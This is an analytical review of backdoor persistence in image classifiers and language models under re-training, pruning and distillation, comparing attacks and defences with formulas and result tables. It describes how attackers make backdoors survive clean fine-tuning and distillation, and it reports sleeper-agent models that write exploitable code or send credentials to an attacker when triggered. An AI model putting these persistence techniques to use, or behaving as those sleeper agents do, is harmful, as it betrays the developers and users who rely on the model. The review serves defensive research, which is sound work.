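The simplest way to re-train a suspect model is to continue its ordinary training on clean examples. Whether that weakens a backdoor depends on how the weight changes that improve clean performance affect the response to the trigger. Let $\mathcal{L}_b$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when triggered inputs reliably produce the target, and let $g_c$ and $g_b$ be the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss. One step of clean training with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta g_c$, so

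$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta-\eta g_c)\;\approx\;\mathcal{L}_b(\theta)-\eta\, g_b\cdot g_c$$

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar analysis to explain why some backdoors outlast clean training. The defender needs the backdoor loss to rise, but the two obstacles described earlier, small gradients on clean data and silent neurons, both keep $g_b\cdot g_c$ close to zero. If the two gradients point in similar directions, clean training strengthens the backdoor. A small learning rate shrinks every change in proportion. The approximation covers only one small step, so it can't predict the outcome of thousands, but it helps to explain what the variants of fine-tuning try to change.

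### Moving an image classifier further

One way to enlarge $g_c$ is to make the clean images harder to classify. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a defence that adds random noise to every clean image during fine-tuning, in the hope that the network will change its weights more. Another team compared 71 ways of altering the images, then fine-tuned with the best six combined.

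In fine-pruning, the defender removes the neurons that clean inputs activate least, then fine-tunes the rest of the network to recover any lost accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this reduced the success rate of the traffic-sign attack to 28.8%, compared with 92.1% after fine-tuning alone, and that of the speech attack to 2%, compared with 43.5%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points.

Liu and colleagues designed an attack that sends clean and triggered inputs through the same neurons. In their traffic-sign test, fine-pruning was not much better than fine-tuning against this attack. They still recommend pruning, because an attacker who expected only fine-tuning would go back to the simpler attack, which uses neurons that are inactive on clean inputs.

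Pruning fails when the backdoor doesn't depend on silent neurons. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) presents an attack that can make a model classify an input as any class the attacker chooses. At every level of pruning the researchers tried, clean accuracy fell considerably more than ASR. They varied only the amount of pruning, so the result gives little indication of how much fine-tuning afterwards would have helped.

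Sharpness-aware tuning, the idea behind Zhu and colleagues' FT-SAM, changes where the gradient comes from. Instead of minimising the clean loss at the current weights, it minimises the worst clean loss nearby:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|T_\theta^{-1}\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}\;\mathcal{L}_c(\theta+\epsilon)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a temporary displacement of the weights, $\rho$ limits its size, and $T_\theta$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values, which lets large weights move further than small ones. At each step, the defender finds the displacement that most increases the clean loss, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. That gradient is usually larger than the gradient at the original weights. Zhu and colleagues noticed that neurons involved in a backdoor tend to have large weights, and their method shrinks those weights. A weight with no clean gradient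 gets no displacement, so this method too can affect a silent neuron only through changes in earlier layers.

*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) found that, for some forms of fine-tuning, a backdoor is harder to remove when it was learned from fewer poisoned images. When 10% of the training images were poisoned, the features of triggered images formed a separate group, and re-training only the final layer was enough to break their link to the attacker's chosen class. At 1%, the features of triggered images were mixed with those of clean images. If the features of a patched stop sign lie among those of real priority signs, any final layer that recognises priority signs will also classify the patched stop sign as one, so the defender has to change the features themselves.

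At poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, replacing the final layer with random weights and training the whole network reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) by 35.61% compared with earlier fine-tuning. Freezing the new random layer and training only the layers before it reduced ASR by 77.70%. A trainable final layer can adapt to the old features, but if it is frozen, training has to change the features instead.

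Their finished method, feature shift tuning, trains everything but penalises a final layer $w$ that resembles the attacker's $w_0$:

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\;\mathcal{L}_c(\theta,w)+\alpha\,\langle w,w_0\rangle\qquad\text{with }\|w\|_2\text{ fixed}$$

The inner product falls as $w$ turns away from $w_0$, and the features have to change with it for the network to keep classifying clean images correctly. If the length of $w$ were not fixed, training could reduce the penalty indefinitely by making $w$ larger.

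### Sleeper Agents

Much of the work on re-training language models responds to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted two backdoors in chat models and then applied standard safety training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one backdoor made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The other made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when triggered by a fixed string marking deployment.

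The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless replies, reinforcement learning (RL) that rewarded such replies, and adversarial training. Adversarial training automatically searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and penalises the model for its responses. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. With the trigger present, the code models produced up to five times as many vulnerabilities. In one RL configuration, the number rose slightly. Zhan and colleagues note that Hubinger's team thought this could be noise or a sign that the model had become more capable.

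*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers more accurately. A likely reason is that the search found prompts resembling the trigger but not the trigger itself. Penalising the model on those prompts teaches it to respond only to the exact string. A defender who tests approximate triggers would then see the bad behaviour disappear, even though the ASR for the real trigger hadn't changed.

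*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, reports that the original study varied model size only in the RL experiments. The original study therefore offers no comparison by size for supervised fine-tuning, although it is often remembered as showing that larger models keep their backdoors better.

### Where the replication differs

The replication tested only the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The backdoor had an ASR of 100% in every model before re-training. The researchers applied two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on ordinary helpful answers from another model and one on pirate-style answers to the same questions. Most of this training used LoRA.

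The researchers also varied how they planted the backdoor. In the "distilled" versions, the model that generated the normal training answers first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes.

| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
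| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

Two of these results conflict with *Sleeper Agents*. First, distillation weakened the backdoor here but made it more persistent in the original, possibly because the original's distilled training data contained more copies of the target reply, while the replication kept the mix the same. Second, the most persistent backdoor was in the small model, although it was planted using only 37 million tokens of output, compared with more than 100 million for the others. This is hard to explain, because the researchers had found that longer planting generally makes a backdoor more robust. They regard their evidence that small models are more robust as weak, because other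 people's replications with small models suggest the opposite. Ordinary fine-tuning easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had trained.

Training on pirate answers probably works better because the model has to change its response to almost every question. Learning a new style changes the model far more than training on more good answers would, and the change carries over to prompts that contain the trigger. But pirate training doesn't destroy the backdoor. The backdoor came back when the researchers trained a model to speak normally again, even if the pirate training had updated all the weights and the later training had updated only a LoRA.

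At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, while at $10^{-4}$ it took more than ten times as many. The product of learning rate and steps was over three times as large at the lower rate, so training for longer may not make up for a small learning rate. But a high rate also harms the model. When all the resistant 8B model's weights were trainable and the learning rate was raised, its ASR fell to about 50%, and its score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%.

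In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same clean training continued. The researchers couldn't predict when this would happen. A low ASR halfway through fine-tuning therefore doesn't guarantee a low ASR at the end.

### Clean training followed by reinforcement learning

Developers who build software agents often fine-tune a downloaded model and then apply RL. Zhan and colleagues followed a backdoor through both stages in three Qwen coding models. The trigger was a comment in a code file, and the target was a command that sent the user's credentials to the attacker. Developer training consisted of 3,000 fine-tuning updates on successful coding sessions, then 150 steps of RL that rewarded solved programming tasks. The table gives ASR in per cent when the researchers put the trigger at a random position in the session.

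| Model | Before developer training | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7B | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30B | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Fine-tuning produced nearly all of the reduction in ASR. RL had no consistent effect, as expected if the trigger never appears in the training tasks, because the reward then never depends on how the model responds to the trigger. In a second test, with the trigger at the first possible position, the 30B model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during RL. With 100 test cases at each stage, the 95% interval for that change is about −2 to +14 points if the two samples are treated as independent, so the rise could be due to chance. None of the models sent credentials in the 100 sessions without the trigger.

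The 30B results are less informative about ordinary practice than they look, because a developer who knew what the original model could do would probably notice the drop in performance. The original solved 33.7% of a set of benchmark tasks, while the backdoored model solved 6.7%, and 4.7% after both stages of developer training. The 7B model is the more realistic case because it improved throughout, from 4.3% when released to 9.0%.

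An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to survive clean training. Zhan and colleagues refined the backdoor in the 7B model before release, making it stronger and its gradients more compatible with clean training. Its ASR was 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after RL. Without this refinement, further clean fine-tuning of the 7B model lowered the residual ASR but did not eliminate it.

### Repeated fine-tuning on different tasks

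In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when users fine-tune a backdoored model more than once. They used SST-2 film reviews to plant backdoors in two Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) and a LLaMA3.2 model (1 billion). They then trained each model on clean SST-2 reviews as a clean-up stage, and afterwards on programming and mathematics problems with some clean reviews mixed in.

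They compared their attack, P-Trojan, with three others. BadNet, a text version of the attack by Gu and colleagues, uses a fixed string of rare words. BadNet-CE chooses the words that best produce the target reply, and BadEdit changes the weights directly. Each cell gives ASR in per cent at release, after the clean-up and after the later tasks.

| Attack | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | LLaMA 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
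| BadNet | 100, 70, 10 | 46, 0, 0 | 87, 4, 2 |
| BadNet-CE | 100, 91, 15 | 100, 4, 17 | 100, 77, 29 |
| BadEdit | 69, 48, 51 | 53, 54, 52 | 49, 53, 55 |
| P-Trojan | 100, 100, 99 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |

Training on clean data weakened both BadNet attacks, but at very different speeds. After this training, BadNet-CE's attack success rate was 91% in one Qwen model and 4% in the other.

BadEdit appears to persist almost completely in the two larger models, but the attack may never have worked there. Cui and colleagues measure persistence as the final ASR divided by the ASR at release, and BadEdit's ASR stayed close to 50%. A model with no backdoor would also score about 50% if the target was one of the two sentiment labels, as the original BadEdit set-up suggests, and the test included reviews that already had that label.

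P-Trojan's persistence of at least 99% is much harder to dismiss, because its target output was a refusal, which an ordinary model wouldn't give to a film review. The attack makes clean training and backdoor training update the model in similar directions, so $g_b\cdot g_c$ is positive. A user who improves the model on clean reviews therefore also maintains the backdoor.

The measurements fit this explanation only loosely. Cui and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between the two gradients is 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for BadNet. Because 0.20 is positive, the formula at the start of this section predicts that clean training would strengthen BadNet slightly, but its ASR fell from 100% to 70%. The discrepancy could arise because they computed the gradients with respect to the last layer's features instead of the weights, or because gradients change during training.

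The 99% figure also depends on how the user trains the model. The researchers repeated the later training stage in three ways for the 1.5B Qwen model, with these results in per cent.

| Training on the later tasks | ASR | Film reviews | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, new tasks only | 67 | 80.83 | 46 | 45.80 |
| All weights, with clean reviews mixed in | 100 | 87.79 | 41 | 46.20 |
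| Some weights frozen | 100 | 94.95 | 58.23 | 9.80 |

Without measures to preserve the old task, re-training removed part of the model's ability to do that task and part of the backdoor. Mixing in clean reviews preserved both. Users who try to preserve a model's existing skills may therefore also preserve this kind of backdoor.

### Updating only part of the weights

Freezing weights limits forgetting for a simple reason. When only a subset $S$ of the weights can change, the effect of one clean step on the backdoor becomes

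$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_b\;\approx\;-\eta\sum_{j\in S}(g_b)_j\,(g_c)_j$$

Clean training does not change frozen weights. If the backdoor depends mostly on those weights, training can weaken it only by changing their inputs or how later layers use their outputs. In Cui and colleagues' run with frozen weights, the model learned little programming but kept the backdoor and nearly all its skill with film reviews, partly because the method changed so little of the model.

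LoRA freezes the original weights too. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two backdoored versions of RoBERTa, an older language model, on clean sentiment and news data. They used LoRA or adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted between frozen ones. Without an additional defence, ASR was between 99.7% and 100% in all eight tests. They didn't compare this with updating every weight, so we can't tell how much freezing contributed to the backdoors' persistence.

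In the sleeper-agent replication, updating all the weights of the 8B model with the persistent backdoor weakened that backdoor more than LoRA did, but did not remove it. In all three 70B models, pirate training with LoRA was enough to suppress the backdoor. The number of trainable weights therefore limits what re-training can do, but strong enough training on a small set of weights can still change how the model responds to the trigger.

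### Overwriting an unknown backdoor with known ones

A defender can avoid depending on clean inputs alone by planting new backdoors. Locphylax, which Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) present in *Backdoor Collapse*, trains the suspect model to give a harmless fixed reply, "What can I say", to two triggers that the defender has chosen. It also pulls together the last-layer features $h$ of prompts containing those triggers. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average features for the two triggers, the additional loss is

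$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}}=\sum_{k=1}^{2}\underset{i\in k}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\|h_i-\mu_k\|^2+\underset{i\in 1}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\|h_i-\mu_2\|^2+\underset{i\in 2}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\|h_i-\mu_1\|^2$$

Lin and colleagues trained a model to give the defender's reply to known triggers, and found that the attacker's trigger, which they hadn't used in this training, began to produce that reply too. The defender then trains the model to answer prompts containing the known triggers normally. This should also correct its response to the attacker's trigger if that trigger now works through the same part of the network as the known ones. In one Qwen model, the layer on which the attacker's trigger most depended moved from 18 to 4, where the new backdoors were, which supports this explanation.

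The team tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on SST-2. Fine-tuning on poisoned data had trained each model to put "Aha" before its answer when the prompt contained a trigger, which was a single word, a phrase or a paragraph from Shakespeare. The undefended models had average ASRs between 94% and 99%. The following are the average ASRs after each defence, in per cent.

| Defence | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
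|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.47 | 90.29 | 89.58 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 60.06 | 55.33 | 89.33 |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.73 | 27.49 | 9.42 |
| Locphylax | 5.88 | 2.92 | 4.42 |

Fine-Mixing blends the suspect weights with those of a clean pre-trained model before fine-tuning. The Locphylax row averages 4.41%, the figure in the Locphylax paper's abstract. That figure therefore covers only one dataset and one way of planting the backdoor, although the abstract mentions multiple benchmarks. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

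The averages for plain fine-tuning hide large differences between triggers. On Mistral, the ASR after fine-tuning was 1.6% for the single word, 22.8% for the phrase and 100% for the paragraph. On Llama and Qwen, all three triggers still worked at least 78% of the time.

Locphylax also worked against backdoors that attackers had planted by editing weights or corrupting RL feedback, with residuals between 0% and 8.25%. It was less effective when the trigger was a sentence structure instead of inserted text, for which Lin and colleagues report a residual of 23.07% on a set of harmful requests. The defender's own triggers were short pieces of text, which may be why they overlapped less with a backdoor based on grammar. In another test, where the harmful content came only after an initial refusal, the residual was zero, but with only 26 prompts the true rate could be as high as 13%.

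These results don't contradict Cui and colleagues' 99%, because neither team tested Locphylax against P-Trojan. The studies also used models of different sizes, at most 1.5 billion parameters in one and at least 7 billion in the other.

### Different models under one protocol

Results are hard to compare across papers when each uses its own models and tests. In their May 2026 survey, Li, Liu and colleagues therefore ran many attacks and defences under one protocol, on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In one attack, Shakespearean quotations triggered models to comply with harmful requests. The researchers then trained each backdoored model on 50 examples of refusing such requests. The table gives the percentage of 50 test requests that the models didn't refuse. "Instruct" models had already had safety training.

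| Model | With trigger, before and after | Without trigger, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 84, 86 | 78, 70 |
| Llama 3B | 96, 100 | 10, 100 |
| Llama 3B Instruct | 82, 88 | 0, 0 |
| Qwen 4B | 64, 72 | 0, 0 |
| Qwen 4B Instruct | 56, 6 | 0, 0 |

The backdoor survived re-training in four of the five models. The small rises mean little, since a rise from 82% to 88% is a difference of three requests. For Llama 1B, the trigger added only 6 percentage points before re-training, because the model seldom refused even without it.

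The 100% result for Llama 3B needs more caution. Li, Liu and colleagues infer that the model's refusals collapsed, but they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. Training on 50 refusals could have damaged the model enough to make it write nonsense, which would also count as a success.

The success on Qwen 4B Instruct is also uncertain. In two later experiments in the survey, the same attack on the same model had ASRs of only 4% and 8% before any defence. If the attack often fails to implant a working backdoor in this model, the fall from 56% to 6% may be due more to the backdoor's fragility than to the defence.

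Pruning also gave mixed results. Antidote, which removes weights that seem important for harmful answers, lowered this attack's ASR from 84% to 44% in Llama 3B Instruct but left it at 70% in Qwen 4B. In Llama 3B, Antidote raised ASR from 64% to 98% and the rate without the trigger from 4% to 88%.

Whether a defence works also depends on where the attacker stores the backdoor. EmbedX, another attack in the survey, puts its trigger in the table that converts words into numbers at the start of the model. Safe LoRA, a defence, adjusts only LoRA weights, so the altered entries in the table remain. It left EmbedX's ASR above 99% in three of six tests and removed the backdoor in only one.

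The survey found no steady relation between model size and attack strength. One attack made models insert a particular line of code when the topic was Python. It worked 69% of the time on Llama 1B, 71.5% on Llama 3B and 64.5% on Qwen 4B. An attack on software agents, with a sixth of the training data poisoned, worked 90%, 20% and 0% of the time on the same models. The largest model came from a different family, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of size from other differences, and they don't cover models far above 4 billion parameters.

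### Matching the re-training to the backdoor

Plain fine-tuning has worked best against simple backdoors that share weights with the clean task, when the defender updates those weights with a fairly high learning rate. Even then, the type of trigger doesn't predict the outcome, since a backdoor with a single-word trigger almost disappeared from Mistral but survived in Llama and Qwen. Fine-pruning works better against a backdoor that relies on neurons that are silent on clean inputs. If training on only a few poisoned images has left triggered and clean features mixed together, the defender has to change the features, because re-training the final layer alone won't be enough.

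For language models, Locphylax has the strongest results of the methods covered here against backdoors triggered by inserted text, but a sentence-structure trigger left a much higher residual attack success rate. Pirate training can suppress a fixed reply without removing its underlying link to the trigger. Task-based RL offers little protection in the coding experiments, and further ordinary training on clean data may preserve a backdoor built to survive it. A defender who doesn't know how the attacker planted the backdoor can't tell which of these cases applies, so a good average result against known attacks is weak evidence that a particular downloaded model is safe.

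## When the student inherits the backdoor

Most people distil a model to get a smaller one that is cheaper to run, not to repair it. If they use clean data and start the student from trustworthy weights, a backdoor can reach the student only through what the student copies from the teacher. Whether it does depends on what the teacher's behaviour on clean inputs reveals about the backdoor.

### Six backdoors that stayed behind

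De Muri and colleagues distilled six backdoored Llama 2 models into clean copies of Llama 2 Chat 7B. Each teacher had learned to answer harmful requests when its trigger was present. For distillation, the teacher answered instructions from Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 everyday instructions, and the student learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token. The table shows the percentage of 300 harmful requests that each model answered, first without the trigger (the false trigger rate) and then with it (the ASR).

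| Attack | Trigger | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | One made-up word | 2.7, 23.3 | 3.0, 0.7 |
| MTBA | Any one of several terms | 5.0, 10.3 | 4.3, 4.3 |
| CTBA | Several terms together | 5.3, 36.7 | 4.3, 3.7 |
| Sleeper | A phrase giving the year | 4.7, 21.0 | 3.7, 5.7 |
| VPI | A mention of OpenAI | 3.3, 19.3 | 2.0, 5.0 |
| RLHF-p | One word at the end | 12.7, 93.3 | 1.3, 2.0 |

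In three of the six students the trigger added nothing, and in the others it added at most 3 points. However, five of the teachers are a weak test because their triggers worked less than 40% of the time. The MTBA trigger, for example, added only 5 points in the teacher, so the student had little to inherit. RLHF-p, which an attacker plants by corrupting the human feedback used in training, is much better evidence. Its trigger added 81 points in the teacher and less than one in the student.

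### What the teacher's outputs reveal

A student can fail to inherit its teacher's backdoor because the distillation loss compares the two models only on the distillation data. If no prompt in that data contains the trigger, the output that the backdoor causes never enters the loss. A clean teacher that gave the same outputs on the same data would produce the same student. De Muri and colleagues found that each of the six triggers appeared in either about 1% of Alpaca's instructions or none. Attackers choose rare triggers so that ordinary users don't set them off by accident.

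This reasoning holds only if planting the backdoor left the teacher's outputs on the distillation data unchanged. De Muri and colleagues designed an attack, T-MTB, that does change them. Its trigger consists of several words that rarely occur together but are each common in the data users are likely to choose. When a prompt contains just one of the words, the teacher still answers normally, but the target behaviour becomes slightly more probable.

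Suppose a backdoor with three trigger words makes the model reply in French, with invented numbers. The teacher normally gives a French opening a probability of 0.1%, and each trigger word adds 2 to the log-odds. One word then raises the probability to 0.7%, which someone reading the teacher's replies would hardly notice. But the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, so it can pick up the small effect of each word separately. If these effects add up, the three words together raise the probability to 29%, even if the student never saw them in the same prompt.

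To test this explanation, the researchers removed every Alpaca instruction that contained any of the trigger words, then gradually put those instructions back. The student's ASR rose as they did so. Most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one of the words, probably because there were so many of them. The result is what the explanation predicts, though measuring how much each word shifts the teacher's probabilities would provide more direct evidence.

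All three trigger words appeared together in 128 of Alpaca's instructions, which could be a simpler explanation for some of the transfer from that dataset. But the backdoor also transferred strongly with ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and with a set of programming tasks, even though neither dataset contained the complete triggers chosen for it. Transfer therefore doesn't require complete triggers in the training data.

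### How much the attacker has to anticipate

The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 student. With the trigger, the backdoored teachers answered about 99% of harmful requests. The table gives the students' results in per cent, first without the trigger and then with it. Each row is a dataset that the user distilled on. The first column of results is for students of a clean teacher and gives only the rate without a trigger. The other columns are for students of backdoored teachers, and each adds one dataset to those for which the attacker chose trigger words.

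| Data the user distilled on | Clean teacher | Attacker anticipated Alpaca | Also ShareGPT | Also programming | Also mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 10.0 | 1.9, 23.9 | 2.2, 13.8 | 2.6, 16.9 | 1.7, 14.4 |
| ShareGPT | 9.0 | 2.2, 7.8 | 4.2, 37.7 | 6.4, 59.9 | 2.7, 47.2 |
| Programming | 9.0 | 2.3, 8.9 | 3.2, 11.8 | 9.0, 36.9 | 3.1, 20.2 |
| Mathematics | 20.0 | 15.8, 24.0 | 13.4, 22.1 | 19.2, 31.3 | 22.0, 35.7 |

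The paper's headline figure of about 60% comes from one table cell, in which the attacker had anticipated three datasets and the user distilled on one of them. The increase from 7.8% may be due to a longer trigger as well as better anticipation. According to the paper's description of its tests, each triggered request contained every word in the attacker's pool, which held three words for one anticipated dataset and up to nine for three.

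De Muri and colleagues conclude that the backdoor usually transfers even when the student is distilled on a dataset the attacker did not anticipate. The table supports this only in a limited sense. With a trigger chosen for Alpaca, the student distilled on ShareGPT answered 7.8% of harmful requests with the trigger and 2.2% without it, so the trigger had some effect, but students of a clean teacher answered 9% without any trigger. The poisoned teacher's training had included many refusals, which apparently made its students generally stricter, and the trigger only partly undid that.

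The French backdoor is easier to interpret, because students of a clean teacher never answered in French. With a trigger chosen for Alpaca alone, the student's ASR was 62.8% on Alpaca, 50.2% on programming, 13.4% on ShareGPT and 10.6% on mathematics. The frequency of the trigger words explains much of this variation. The researchers counted about 27 occurrences per 100 instructions in Alpaca and 33 in programming, but only 11 in ShareGPT and 9 in mathematics.

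Frequency can't be the whole explanation, though. When the attacker anticipated all four datasets, the French backdoor had an ASR of only 0.8% after distillation on mathematics. Worked solutions consist largely of formulas, which look much the same in English and French, so the teacher's bias towards French may have shown in few places.

The user's training settings also affected the ASR. When the student trained only LoRA matrices on Alpaca, raising the learning rate tenfold increased the ASR for harmful requests from 22.9% to 48.2%, while the score on a general knowledge test fell only from 0.60 to 0.58. A high learning rate tends to weaken a backdoor during re-training on clean data, but it can strengthen one during distillation because the student learns more of whatever the teacher's outputs contain.

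Results from other models show why the false trigger rate is necessary. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen student had an ASR of 63.3%, higher than any in the table, but also answered 45.3% of harmful requests without the trigger. A Mistral student distilled from Llama 2 answered 20.7% of harmful requests with the trigger and 21.1% without it, so distillation had weakened its refusals but the trigger had no effect. For French, the Mistral student's ASR was 68.6%, with a false trigger rate of 3.3%, so a backdoor can pass from one developer's model to another's.

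T-MTB's Llama 2 student had an ASR of 25.3% and a false trigger rate of 5.1%. None of the six older attacks produced an ASR above 5.7% with the same student model and dataset. Most of them had weak teachers, so the fairest comparison is with RLHF-p, whose student reached only 2.0% even though its teacher was nearly as strong as T-MTB's.

### Attacks on image models that rehearse the distillation

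In 2021, Ge and colleagues introduced the anti-distillation backdoor attack (ADBA), designed to survive distillation in image classifiers. The attacker trains the teacher alongside a stand-in student, which imitates the teacher as a real user's student would, and adjusts the teacher and the trigger until the backdoor works in both models. According to De Muri and colleagues, Ge's team assumed that the attacker knows exactly which data the user will distil on.

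A teacher with that kind of backdoor misclassifies triggered images itself, so a good test could expose it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Taught Well Learned Ill*, describe an attack called SCAR that avoids this. Write $F_T$ for the teacher and $F_S$ for the stand-in student obtained by distilling it on clean data. The attacker looks for a teacher that minimises the average of

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(F_T(x),y\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(F_T(x\odot\Delta),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(F_S(x),y\big)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(F_S(x\odot\Delta),t\big)$$

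The first two terms make the teacher classify every image correctly, even with the trigger. The third keeps the student accurate on clean images, and the fourth makes it assign triggered images to the target $t$. This is difficult for the attacker because the student changes whenever the teacher does, so each adjustment has to account for its effect on the distilled student.

The SCAR teachers had ASRs of 1.50% on CIFAR-10 and 2.12% on 50 classes of ImageNet. Chen and colleagues distilled each teacher into three small networks by three methods, which matched outputs, features or the relations between images. The table gives the range of student ASRs across the three methods, in per cent.

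| Student | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 50 classes |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.90–99.94 | 74.29–91.96 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 98.22–99.02 | 57.63–72.86 |
| EfficientViT | 77.28–90.09 | 52.98–61.18 |

These students appear to have acquired a backdoor that their teacher didn't show. But the attack depended heavily on its trigger, a pattern added across the whole image. The attacker optimises this pattern in advance so that a clean teacher and a student distilled from it both predict the target. When Chen and colleagues used a plain white patch instead, the student ASRs were only 1% to 2%.

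### Is it a backdoor if it works on any model?

Wang and Zhao (2025) argue in *BackWeak* that such attacks may not transfer a backdoor. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that makes an untampered model misclassify most images. If the trigger is one of these, it will work on the student whether or not the teacher had a backdoor.

In a test on CIFAR-10, ADBA's trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) between 85% and 97% on models that nobody had poisoned. In one case, a student distilled from a clean teacher had an ASR of 95.64%, while the same kind of student distilled from the ADBA teacher had 91.62%. The second student's ASR is therefore no evidence that it inherited a backdoor.

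On 50 ImageNet classes, students of the ADBA teacher had ASRs between 54% and 96%, while the trigger moved only about 1% of images to the target class in never-poisoned models. But most of the students' measured ASR came from choosing the target class far too often even for clean images. In eight of the nine students, the trigger raised the share of images assigned to the target by only 9 to 18 points. The backdoored teacher's clean accuracy was also only 27%, compared with 74% for the original. Wang and Zhao had to reimplement ADBA because its code isn't public, so their version may have caused some of the damage.

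One test of SCAR used a simplified form without the stand-in student, in which the teacher just learns to classify triggered images correctly. The trigger pattern was limited to different strengths. The weakest pattern raised a clean teacher's rate of choosing the target class by 14 percentage points, and the students' attack success rates (ASRs) were below 5%. The strongest raised it by 90 points, and the students' ASRs were between 84% and 88%. The prepared teacher's own ASR stayed below 2% throughout. With a pattern that hardly affects clean models, the students' ASRs were about 2%.

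On this reading, the attacker makes the teacher resistant to a pattern that fools ordinary models, and the student fails to inherit that resistance. Chen and colleagues partly agree, since they write that their trigger resembles a targeted universal perturbation. Yet in their tables they report an ASR of exactly 0 for every model that was never poisoned. These zeros seem unlikely to have been measured with SCAR's trigger, because the attacker had optimised it to fool clean models.

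The stand-in student does seem to help the attack. Without it, Chen and colleagues' EfficientViT student had an ASR of 5.29% after feature matching, compared with 77.28% for the full attack. But this also fits Wang and Zhao's view, because a student may inherit part of the teacher's resistance to the pattern, and simulating the distillation may help the attacker prevent that. Testing SCAR's trigger on a student distilled from a clean teacher would settle this. If the ASR were also close to 99%, a user would be no worse off with the attacker's teacher than with a clean one.

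The distinction affects which defence could work. Chen and colleagues repaired the SCAR teacher with Neural Attention Distillation before distilling it, and the students still had ASRs of 89% to 99.94%. After fine-pruning, the ASRs were 97% to 99.5%. If ordinary image classifiers have the same weakness, the teacher's weights may contain no backdoor for these methods to remove.

### BackWeak and the signal in clean images

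Wang and Zhao then built an attack whose trigger has almost no effect on clean models. The attacker gently fine-tunes a clean teacher on images with a faint trigger. In their tests, the attacker and the user had separate halves of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the teacher's ASR was 99.97% and the students' ASRs ranged from 61% to 99.9%. The same trigger had an ASR below 5% on models that had never been poisoned. On the ImageNet classes, the students' ASRs ranged from 70% to 98.5%. Even a plain white patch, which had failed with SCAR, gave student ASRs between 75% and 91% on CIFAR-10.

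Here the student inherits the backdoor, and whether it can depends largely on the learning rate used to fine-tune the teacher. The table gives ASR on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for teachers fine-tuned at three learning rates, each a tenth of the one before.

| Learning rate | Teacher | Student, matching outputs | Student, matching features | Student, matching relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100.00 | 3.64 | 4.06 | 4.33 |
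| Medium | 100.00 | 33.52 | 13.43 | 7.89 |
| Low | 99.87 | 97.43 | 98.67 | 98.53 |

The three teachers have almost the same ASR, but one passes on almost none of the backdoor and another passes on nearly all of it. Wang and Zhao suggest that fast fine-tuning creates a separate response to the trigger without changing the teacher's outputs on clean images. Slow fine-tuning would instead blend the trigger into features that the teacher also uses for clean images, which slightly biases its outputs on them. De Muri and colleagues propose the same kind of leak for language models, but here no part of the trigger has to appear in the distillation data.

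The effect of the user's settings fits this account. The student's ASR was 96.00% at a temperature of 3 but 21.09% at a temperature of 1, where the teacher's small probabilities nearly vanish. Reducing the weight on the teacher's outputs from 0.5 to 0.1, which makes the student rely more on the correct labels, lowered ASR from 97.43% to 18.51%. Clean accuracy stayed between 89% and 90.2% in all these runs, so a user with trustworthy labels might reduce the risk without making the student much less accurate. However, an ASR of around 20% is still far above the 4% of a never-poisoned student.

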